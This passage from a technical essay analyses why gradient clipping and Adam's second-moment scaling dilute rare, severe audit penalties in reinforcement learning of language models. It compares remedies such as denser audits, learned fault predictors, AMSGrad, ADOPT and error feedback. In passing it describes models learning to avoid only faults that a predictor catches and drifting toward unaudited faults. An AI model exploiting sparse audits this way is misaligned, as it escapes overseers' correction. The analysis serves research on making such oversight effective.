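For Qwen3-1.7B trained on programming, AdamW's learning rate divided by √v + ε was between 1 and 10 for most weights, which implies that √v was between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. This was measured after only 50 steps, when the stored v had reached about 5 percent of its long-run level, so typical gradient entries were about 4.5 times as large as √v. Over 1.7 billion weights, this corresponds to a gradient norm of roughly 0.02 to 0.2.

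The running example uses a norm of 0.3, so it somewhat overstates how often penalties would be needed in this run. With a clipping threshold of 1, they would be needed in about one step in 6 for a norm of 0.2, and about one step in 50 for a norm of 0.02. The required frequency also depends on the direction of the gradients, because much of an ordinary gradient is noise that doesn't push steadily toward the fault, and part of a penalty's gradient doesn't push against the fault.

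Mukherjee and colleagues assessed gradient noise by comparing each new gradient with Adam's running average of earlier ones. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given answers, the cosine similarity between them was 0.997. In reinforcement learning it was −0.007, so the new gradient was almost unrelated to the average.

They see this as a sign that the training problem changes as the model does, which makes old gradients misleading. Noise alone would also explain it. If the average gradient stays constant and the noise is 10 times as large as that average, the expected cosine is about 0.04. If the noise is 25 times as large, the expected cosine falls to 0.007. With that much noise, an unclipped penalty 1,000 times the average gradient would offset about 600 ordinary steps under Adam with β2 = 0.999, twice the 300 estimated earlier for noise 10 times as large. This estimate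 is rough because the reported cosine comes from a single step of one run for each type of training.

Run length also matters, because in a short run an unclipped penalty could bring ordinary learning almost to a halt. Mukherjee and colleagues trained for 270 steps on mathematics and 500 on the puzzles, fewer than the 1,000 or so steps over which Adam's second moment averages at β2 = 0.999. In runs this short, Adam's bias correction makes v̂ nearly a plain average of all squared gradients so far, and one early penalty can dominate it for the rest of the run. In the constant-gradient model, an unclipped penalty with a severity ratio of 1,000 at step 100 shrinks the next ordinary updates about a hundredfold, and at step 400 they are still 47 times smaller than normal. The penalty pushes the weight back by only about 10 learning rates, compared with 32 late in a long run.

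### Much longer momentum

Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* that averaging over more old gradients improved training. This suggests that the problem is noise, because averaging over more old gradients should make training worse if they are misleading.

They first explain why Mukherjee and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from momentum. In a simplified model with one question and a fixed set of answers, the benefit of momentum at a fixed β1 such as 0.9 shrinks in proportion to the learning rate η. Random differences between runs shrink only in proportion to √η, so at a small learning rate they hide the benefit. If β1 moves closer to 1 as η falls, so that η/(1 − β1) stays constant, the benefit remains and exceeds the random differences once η is small enough.

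Each setting was run 50,000 times in simulations with ten possible answers, three of them correct. At the smallest learning rate, the average benefit of β1 = 0.9 was 0.045 times the standard deviation between runs, compared with 3.8 times for the adjusted β1.

Tests on language models gave similar results. On Qwen3-4B-Base, a much larger β1 gave higher accuracy than either 0.9 or no momentum, under both SGD and AdamW. On Qwen2.5-32B, AdamW reached 44.2 percent without momentum, 44.3 percent with β1 = 0.9 and 46.1 percent with β1 = 1 − 10⁻⁹, averaged over three runs after 150 steps. The largest β1 corresponds to an averaging window of a billion steps, so with bias correction the first average m̂ is practically a plain average of every gradient since the start of training.

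A β1 this close to 1 could also preserve the effect of a rare penalty, because the momentum then approaches the average gradient, as in the artificial test by Zhou and colleagues. In the one-parameter model, the gradient averaged over many penalty intervals has the correct sign whenever the severity ratio exceeds the SGD threshold, and dividing by √v changes only the speed. With a penalty every 1,000 steps and β2 = 0.95, the required severity ratio falls from 5 trillion to about 1,000.

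The calculation doesn't mean that raising β1 would be enough, because clipping would still remove the penalty's severity before Adam averages the gradients. A run of 150 steps is also much too short to average over penalties 1,000 steps apart. In a longer run, the average would include gradients from earlier versions of the model, so it would keep correcting a fault after the fault had disappeared. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on η/(1 − β1) that prevents overshooting in their simplified model, but their theory and experiments don't cover rare penalties.

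### Testing severity at a fixed expected cost

A direct test would vary the penalty and the audit rate while keeping their product constant, and repeat the runs with different optimizers. The next table shows the one-parameter model's predictions for the batch of 512 answers when a tenth of them contain the fault and the expected penalty is twice the gain. A positive average gradient means the fault becomes more common.

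| Audit rate | Penalty | Average gradient under SGD, no clipping | Average gradient under SGD, threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.01 | 200 | −0.3 | −0.18 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | −0.3 | +0.24 |

Without clipping, all three policies should reduce the fault equally fast on average. With clipping, the first should reduce it as fast as before, the second should reduce it more slowly, and the third should make it more common. Even without clipping, Adam with β2 = 0.95 should also weaken the third policy, as calculated earlier.

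None of the studies by Garg, Kulkarni, Mukherjee, Wang and their colleagues made this comparison. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* came closer by raising the fine from 5 to 50 while lowering the audit rate to match. But a difference between two such runs could come from the optimizer, the group baseline, or the small number of faults that the audits happened to catch, so this experiment doesn't isolate the optimizer's effect on a rare penalty either.

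The test wouldn't need an especially long run. In 270 steps, the policy with the rarest audits would produce about 14 penalties. Under SGD without clipping, seven would be enough to outweigh the ordinary gradients, and the chance of getting fewer than seven is about 2 percent. With clipping, more than 60 steps would have to contain a penalty to outweigh them. The main risk is that each unclipped penalty would move the weights about 39 times as far as an ordinary step. Qwen3-8B tolerated a tenfold increase in step length, but its training collapsed at a hundredfold increase.

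## Which changes to training keep a rare penalty's weight?

A trainer can preserve a rare penalty's weight by changing how the penalty arrives or how the optimizer handles it. The comparison of these options uses an ordinary gradient of g = 0.3, a clipping threshold of c = 1 and a penalty gradient of 300, so the severity ratio R is 1,000. One penalty arrives every 500 steps, so the expected penalty is twice the gain from the fault. In the batch of 512 answers, a tenth of which have the fault, this means auditing one answer in 25,600 and giving each detected fault an advantage of −51,200.

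Under plain SGD, the average gradient is −0.3, and the fault declines. With clipping, the average is +0.297, because each penalty undoes only about 3 of the 499 ordinary steps between penalties. A remedy works if it makes the average update reduce the fault again. The results below are calculated from the one-parameter model, except for numbers attributed to a named study.

### Smaller penalties and larger batches

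The most direct change is to audit more often and lower the penalty to match. In the batch of 512, auditing one answer in 200 makes the penalty roughly balance the gain. Auditing one in 100, with a penalty of 200, restores 60 percent of the penalty's effect under SGD, and auditing one in ten, with a penalty of 20, restores all of it. These rates require about 130, 256 and 2,560 times as many audits as planned, so the trainer loses the saving from rare audits.

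An automatic test that runs on every answer can sometimes replace the extra audits. If it catches one fault in ten, a penalty of 20 has its full effect. However, the test must miss faults at random. If it always misses the same kind, the model learns to avoid only the other kinds.

Larger batches also reduce the bias from clipping, and they don't require a higher audit rate. In the test case, penalty and gain balance at about 67,000 answers per batch. At 154,000 answers, the penalty gradient falls to 1, and the average movement regains about 60 percent of its strength under SGD. A run of 270 steps with 512 answers each produces about 138,000 answers, enough for only two batches of 67,000. The trainer would have to generate far more answers or accept very few updates.

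Ordinary training doesn't need batches nearly this large. Lobanov and Koloskova estimated ρ, the ratio in their strong growth condition, while training an image classifier with 11 million parameters. Their highest estimate was 106, and clipped SGD trained well with batches of 128. In the test case, ρ is about a million because one answer in 256,000 supplies nearly all of the squared gradient.

### Predicting the penalty

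The trainer could train a second model to predict the probability that an answer contains the fault, and subtract twice that probability from every answer's reward instead of waiting for an audit. If the predictions are accurate, a faulty answer gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2. The gradient is then about −0.3 in every step, which is too small to clip and causes no spike in Adam's second moment v.

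The predictor can have the same problem as the original model, though. Suppose it learns the penalty from all answers by minimizing the squared error, as a PPO critic typically does. Even if it predicts the same value for every answer, it should learn the average penalty per answer, −0.2. But the average penalty in a batch is zero in 499 of 500 steps and −100 in the other. If the program clips the predictor's gradient at 1, the prediction settles at about −0.002, a hundredth of the correct value.

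Training the predictor only on audited answers avoids this, because it then learns from yes-or-no labels, a tenth of which are positive however rare audits are. But rare audits produce few labels. At one audit in 25,600 answers, the run of 270 steps yields about five labels. At one in 1,000, it yields 138, of which about 14 show the fault. Once the fault has fallen to 1 percent of answers, 138 audits find about 1.4 cases on average, and they find none in a quarter of runs.

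Imperfect predictions may be enough. If the predictor flags a share d of faulty answers and a share u of sound ones, and each flagged answer pays k, the fault becomes unprofitable when

k · (d − u) > 1

With a charge of 2, the predictor must flag faulty answers at least 50 percentage points more often than sound ones. A charge of 10 lowers the required gap to 10 points, but a sound answer that is wrongly flagged then loses five times as much reward. Training also tends to push the model toward faults that the predictor misses, so the trainer needs fresh audits throughout the run to update the predictor.

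### Letting the whole gradient through

Under SGD, a clipping threshold of 150 would let the penalty balance the gain, and a threshold of 300 would preserve the penalty's full effect. But the higher threshold would also let through an accidental spike 1,000 times as large as an ordinary gradient.

Clipping also lets ordinary training take larger steps. Lobanov and Koloskova tuned SGD on the image classifier separately with and without clipping. The best learning rate without clipping was 0.01, about 100 times smaller than the effective step size with clipping, and it still gave worse results. A trainer who raises the threshold may therefore have to slow all learning to keep the run stable.

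Plain SGD may be more workable for language models trained with reinforcement learning, since it roughly matched AdamW in tests by Mukherjee and colleagues. It also reduced peak memory use by 15.7 GB for a 1.7-billion-parameter model because it stores no running averages. But in the test case, an unclipped penalty causes a step ten times as large as the steps that made their training collapse, though only once every 500 steps. A learning rate low enough to offset this would slow ordinary learning.

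### Changing Adam's denominator

The next three remedies change how Adam uses v. They make little difference while clipping at c = 1 reduces the penalty's gradient to 3.3 times the size of an ordinary one, so we assume that the trainer has turned clipping off.

Raising β2 makes Adam divide penalties and ordinary gradients by nearly the same number. Evenly spaced penalties 500 steps apart need a severity ratio of about 14 million at β2 = 0.95, but only 567 at 0.999 and 526 at 0.9996, compared with 499 for SGD. When a run goes badly, Zhang and colleagues advise raising β2 as batches get smaller, then trying values of β1 below √β2.

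Raising β2 restores the balance between rare penalties and ordinary gradients, but it slows learning. With R = 1,000 and N = 500, √v settles at about 45 times its normal value, so the parameter moves about 45 times more slowly in both directions. If gradient noise is ten times the average gradient, √v is already high without penalties, and the parameter moves only about 4.6 times more slowly. A high β2 also makes loss spikes more likely, as seen in several pre-training experiments.

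#### AMSGrad

Reddi and colleagues trace Adam's failure to a learning rate that can rise again after a large gradient. In SGD and in AdaGrad, an older method that averages all past squared gradients, the effective learning rate never increases. Their variant of Adam, AMSGrad, gives Adam the same property by remembering the largest second moment so far:

Vₜ = max(Vₜ₋₁, vₜ)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · mₜ / √Vₜ

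After a few penalties, V hardly changes, so AMSGrad divides all gradients by nearly the same number. A penalty then outweighs the gain whenever R exceeds N − 1, as under SGD, whatever the value of β2.

However, the slowdown never ends, whereas Adam would return to normal speed some thousands of steps after the last penalty. In the test case, √V reaches about 50 times the ordinary gradient at β2 = 0.999 and 224 times at β2 = 0.95. Raising the overall learning rate to compensate would make weights that the penalty barely affected move 50 or 224 times too fast, because AMSGrad stores a separate V for every weight.

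The weight also moves 499 learning rates toward the fault before the first penalty arrives. After that, each 500-step cycle moves it back by only about 10 learning rates at β2 = 0.999, so undoing the initial drift takes about 25,000 steps. At β2 = 0.95, it takes more than 100,000 steps.

The guarantee for AMSGrad has a similar weakness. Reddi and colleagues assume that gradients are bounded and shrink the learning rate in proportion to 1/√t. The first term of their limit on the total excess loss is proportional to √V, so one extreme gradient weakens the guarantee for the rest of the run.

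#### ADOPT

Taniguchi and colleagues change two things in Adam. Their optimizer, ADOPT, leaves the current gradient out of the second moment that divides it, and it divides each gradient before adding it to the momentum:

mₜ = β1 · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1) · gₜ / max(√vₜ₋₁, ε)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · mₜ

This optimizer scales gₜ using vₜ₋₁ and only then updates v with gₜ, so a penalty can't inflate its own denominator. If penalties arrive at random, vₜ₋₁ doesn't help predict whether the next step will have one. The expected contribution to the momentum is then the true average gradient divided by a number fixed in advance, so it has the right sign at every step. Evenly spaced penalties gain some weight, because each one arrives when v is lowest. At β2 = 0.999, they outweigh the other gradients once the severity ratio reaches about 440, compared with 499 under SGD.

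Taniguchi and colleagues prove that with a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, their measure of the remaining gradient falls at the rate 1/√T over T steps for any β2. The proof assumes a smooth loss with a lower bound, gradient estimates that are correct on average, and a limit on the average squared gradient. This is the best possible rate for such problems, apart from a constant factor. The guarantees for AMSGrad need the stronger assumption that no single gradient exceeds a fixed size.

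Taniguchi and colleagues tested the optimizers on an artificial problem that resembles a rare penalty. The gradient is k² with probability 1/k and −k otherwise, so the rare gradient is k times as large in magnitude as the common one, and the average is always +1. At k = 10, Adam reached the right answer only with β2 = 0.999, while AMSGrad and ADOPT reached it quickly at every β2 tested. At k = 50, Adam failed even with β2 = 0.999, and AMSGrad was much slower than ADOPT. Taniguchi and colleagues explain that AMSGrad's guarantee depends on the largest squared gradient, which is of order k⁴, while ADOPT's depends on the average squared gradient, which is of order k³. ADOPT failed at k = 50 when either of its two changes to Adam was removed.

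ADOPT also performed well in more practical tests. With batches of 96 instead of 480 in pre-training GPT-2, an early language model, Adam had loss spikes and failed to converge, while ADOPT trained stably. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, accuracy after 300 passes through the data was 81.50 percent with ADOPT, 81.26 with AdamW and 81.17 with AMSGrad. None of these tests included deliberate penalties.

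ADOPT lacks Adam's limit on the size of a single step. In the constant-gradient model, the first penalty moves the weight by a total of 1,000 times the learning rate. The first step accounts for 100 times the learning rate, compared with about 3 under Adam with β2 = 0.999. ADOPT can also become unstable when a weight's early gradients are close to zero, because the next gradient is then divided by a number close to zero. Taniguchi and colleagues therefore offer a version that caps each divided gradient at a limit proportional to t^(1/4), where t is the step number.

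The cap preserves the guarantee for long runs but weakens a severe penalty in short ones. A cap of exactly t^(1/4) is only 10 at step 10,000. With evenly spaced penalties at β2 = 0.999, the test penalty starts to outweigh the gain after about 16,000 steps. At β2 = 0.95, ordinary updates recover between penalties, and the cap becomes high enough only after about 10 billion steps.

### Carrying the remainder forward

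Clipping normally discards whatever exceeds the threshold. Error feedback saves it for later. Elesedy and Hutter (2023), in *U-Clip*, keep the excess in a buffer b and add it to the next gradient before clipping:

sₜ = clip(gₜ + bₜ)

bₜ₊₁ = gₜ + bₜ − sₜ

The weights move according to sₜ. Elesedy and Hutter show that the total difference between the clipped updates and the original gradients stays below a constant, so the average bias goes to zero. They tested the method on image classification.

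In the test case, the penalty of 300 moves the weights by 1, and the other 299 goes into the buffer. Each later step applies another 1 from the buffer, and the ordinary gradient cancels 0.3 more, so the buffer is empty after about 230 steps. The other 269 steps of the cycle move the weights toward the fault as usual, and the total over the cycle is −150, the same as under SGD. The buffer doesn't grow without limit as long as the norm of the average gradient is below the threshold.

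Error feedback also changes Adam's input by spreading one spike into a steady push over 230 steps. At β2 = 0.999, the balance between movement away from the fault and movement toward it is close to that of SGD. At β2 = 0.95, Adam soon adjusts to the size of either gradient and moves about one learning rate per step in both directions, so the 230 steps away from the fault and the 269 steps toward it nearly cancel.

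The main drawback is delay, because the buffer stores a gradient for the model that wrote the faulty answer, and reinforcement learning changes that model at every step. By step 230, the stored gradient may no longer reduce the fault, or the fault may already be gone while the buffer is still applying the penalty. In a run of 270 steps, applying one penalty would take up most of the training. Mukherjee and colleagues measured weak alignment between new and old gradients, but noise could also cause this, so it doesn't show how quickly a stored penalty goes out of date.

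Storing the penalized answer instead of its gradient would address part of this problem. The trainer could include the answer in each batch for a few hundred steps, with a smaller negative advantage, and recompute its gradient each time. But repeated training on one answer may teach the model to avoid that answer's wording rather than its fault. PPO's ratio clipping would also remove the answer's gradient once the answer had become 20 percent less likely than when the model wrote it.

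#### What Clip21 does differently

Clip21, the method from Khirirat and colleagues, also uses the name error feedback, but it doesn't save the excess. It keeps an estimate e of the gradient and clips the distance between that estimate and the new gradient:

eₜ = eₜ₋₁ + clip(gₜ − eₜ₋₁)

Training then updates the weights using the estimate e. In distributed training, each computer keeps its own estimate, and the program averages them. If a gradient stays the same, its estimate moves toward it by up to c, the clipping limit, at each step until the two match. With c = 1, the estimate would take about 300 steps to reach a gradient that jumped from near 0 to −300 and stayed there.

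When a penalty lasts only one step, however, the estimate moves from +0.3 to −0.7 and returns to +0.3 in the next step, so the other 299 units of the penalty are lost. Penalties must appear in more than 30 percent of steps to outweigh the gain, compared with 23 percent under ordinary clipping. With a single computer, the formula is the one Schaipp and colleagues use to estimate a median, which explains why a rare outlier has little effect.

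Khirirat and colleagues prove that Clip21 converges as fast as gradient descent without clipping, but only with full gradients. Islamov, Horváth and colleagues (2025), in *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates*, show that the guarantee doesn't extend to noisy gradients. They analyze an idealized version that knows the true gradient and clips only the noise:

eₜ = true gradient + clip(noise)

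Even Clip21 can fail on a simple convex problem. In simulations, it started near the solution with a small step size and still moved away at clipping thresholds of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and adding more computers didn't help.

In the test case, the true gradient is −0.3, so the noise is +0.6 on an ordinary step and about −300 on a step with a penalty. Clipping leaves the first unchanged and shrinks the second to −1. The clipped noise averages about +0.6 instead of zero, so the weights move by +0.297 per step, the same wrong result as under ordinary clipping.

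Islamov and colleagues repair the method with Clip21-SGD2M, which averages gradients over many steps before clipping and smooths the combined update with a second momentum. It converges with high probability under sub-Gaussian noise, in which larger values quickly become extremely unlikely. A penalty of fixed size meets this condition, but only if the constant σ in the assumption is much larger than the noise's standard deviation. In the test case, the standard deviation is 13 and σ has to be about 115. The first momentum would have to average over about 300 steps to bring the penalty within the clipping threshold, so the penalty would again mostly affect later versions of the model.

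### When the penalty is a mistake

Clipping and normalization exist partly because a huge gradient may come from a mistake. An auditor can misread a sound proof, or a faulty program can assign the penalty to the wrong answer. If a change to training gives penalties the weight of 1,000 ordinary steps, mistaken penalties get that weight too.

A long step does more harm when the penalty is false. A true penalty partly reverses a drift toward the fault that has built up over ordinary steps. With no such drift to reverse, a false penalty pushes the model away from good reasoning, and ordinary rewards may need 1,000 steps to repair the harm, provided the long step hasn't broken something else.

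The next table compares the remedies. The middle column assumes a true penalty every 500 steps, unless the remedy changes how often penalties arrive. The last column assumes one false penalty that acts against a useful skill whose ordinary gradient is 0.3.

| Remedy | Do true penalties reduce the fault? | Effect of one false penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None, clipping at 1 | No | Undoes about 3 ordinary steps |
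| Penalty of 200, one answer in 100 audited | Yes | Undoes about 4 ordinary steps |
| Batches of 154,000 answers | Yes | Undoes about 3 steps, each with 300 times as many answers |
| Learned predictor | Yes, if accurate enough | Slightly raises the charge on similar answers |
| SGD with a threshold of 300 or none | Yes | Undoes 1,000 ordinary steps at once |
| Adam without clipping, β2 = 0.999 | Yes | Undoes 32 ordinary steps and slows learning for thousands |
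| AMSGrad without clipping, β2 = 0.999 | Yes, very slowly | Undoes 32 ordinary steps and slows learning 32-fold for good |
| ADOPT without clipping or a cap | Yes | Undoes 1,000 ordinary steps, mostly within 20 steps |
| Error feedback with SGD | Yes | Undoes 1,000 ordinary steps over about 230 steps |
| Clip21 | No | Undoes about 3 ordinary steps |

Auditing more often and using a learned predictor are the remedies least affected by mistakes, because they rely on many judgments and one error has little effect. They also need the most audits. The remedies that keep audits rare depend heavily on each audit being correct.

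False penalties also make up a larger share of all penalties as training makes the fault rarer. Suppose auditors always detect the fault but wrongly penalize 1 percent of sound answers. When a tenth of answers contain the fault, about 8 percent of penalties are false. When one in 1,000 does, about 91 percent are. If the errors are random, they hardly change the average gradient, since the expected penalty is 0.02 for a sound answer and 2 for a faulty one. But when the fault is that rare, nearly every long step comes from penalizing a sound answer. If auditors tend to misjudge unusual but correct proofs, the errors don't cancel, and the model learns to avoid such proofs.

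A second audit for each severe penalty would reduce the risk of penalizing a sound answer. When a tenth of answers contain the fault, about 11 percent of audits lead to a penalty, so repeating those adds about 11 percent to the auditing work. If the two auditors' errors are independent, they wrongly penalize one sound answer in 10,000 instead of one in 100. Error feedback applies the penalty gradually, which leaves time for the second audit. If the second auditor rejects the penalty after 50 steps, less than a quarter of it will have reached the weights, and the trainer can delete the rest from the buffer.
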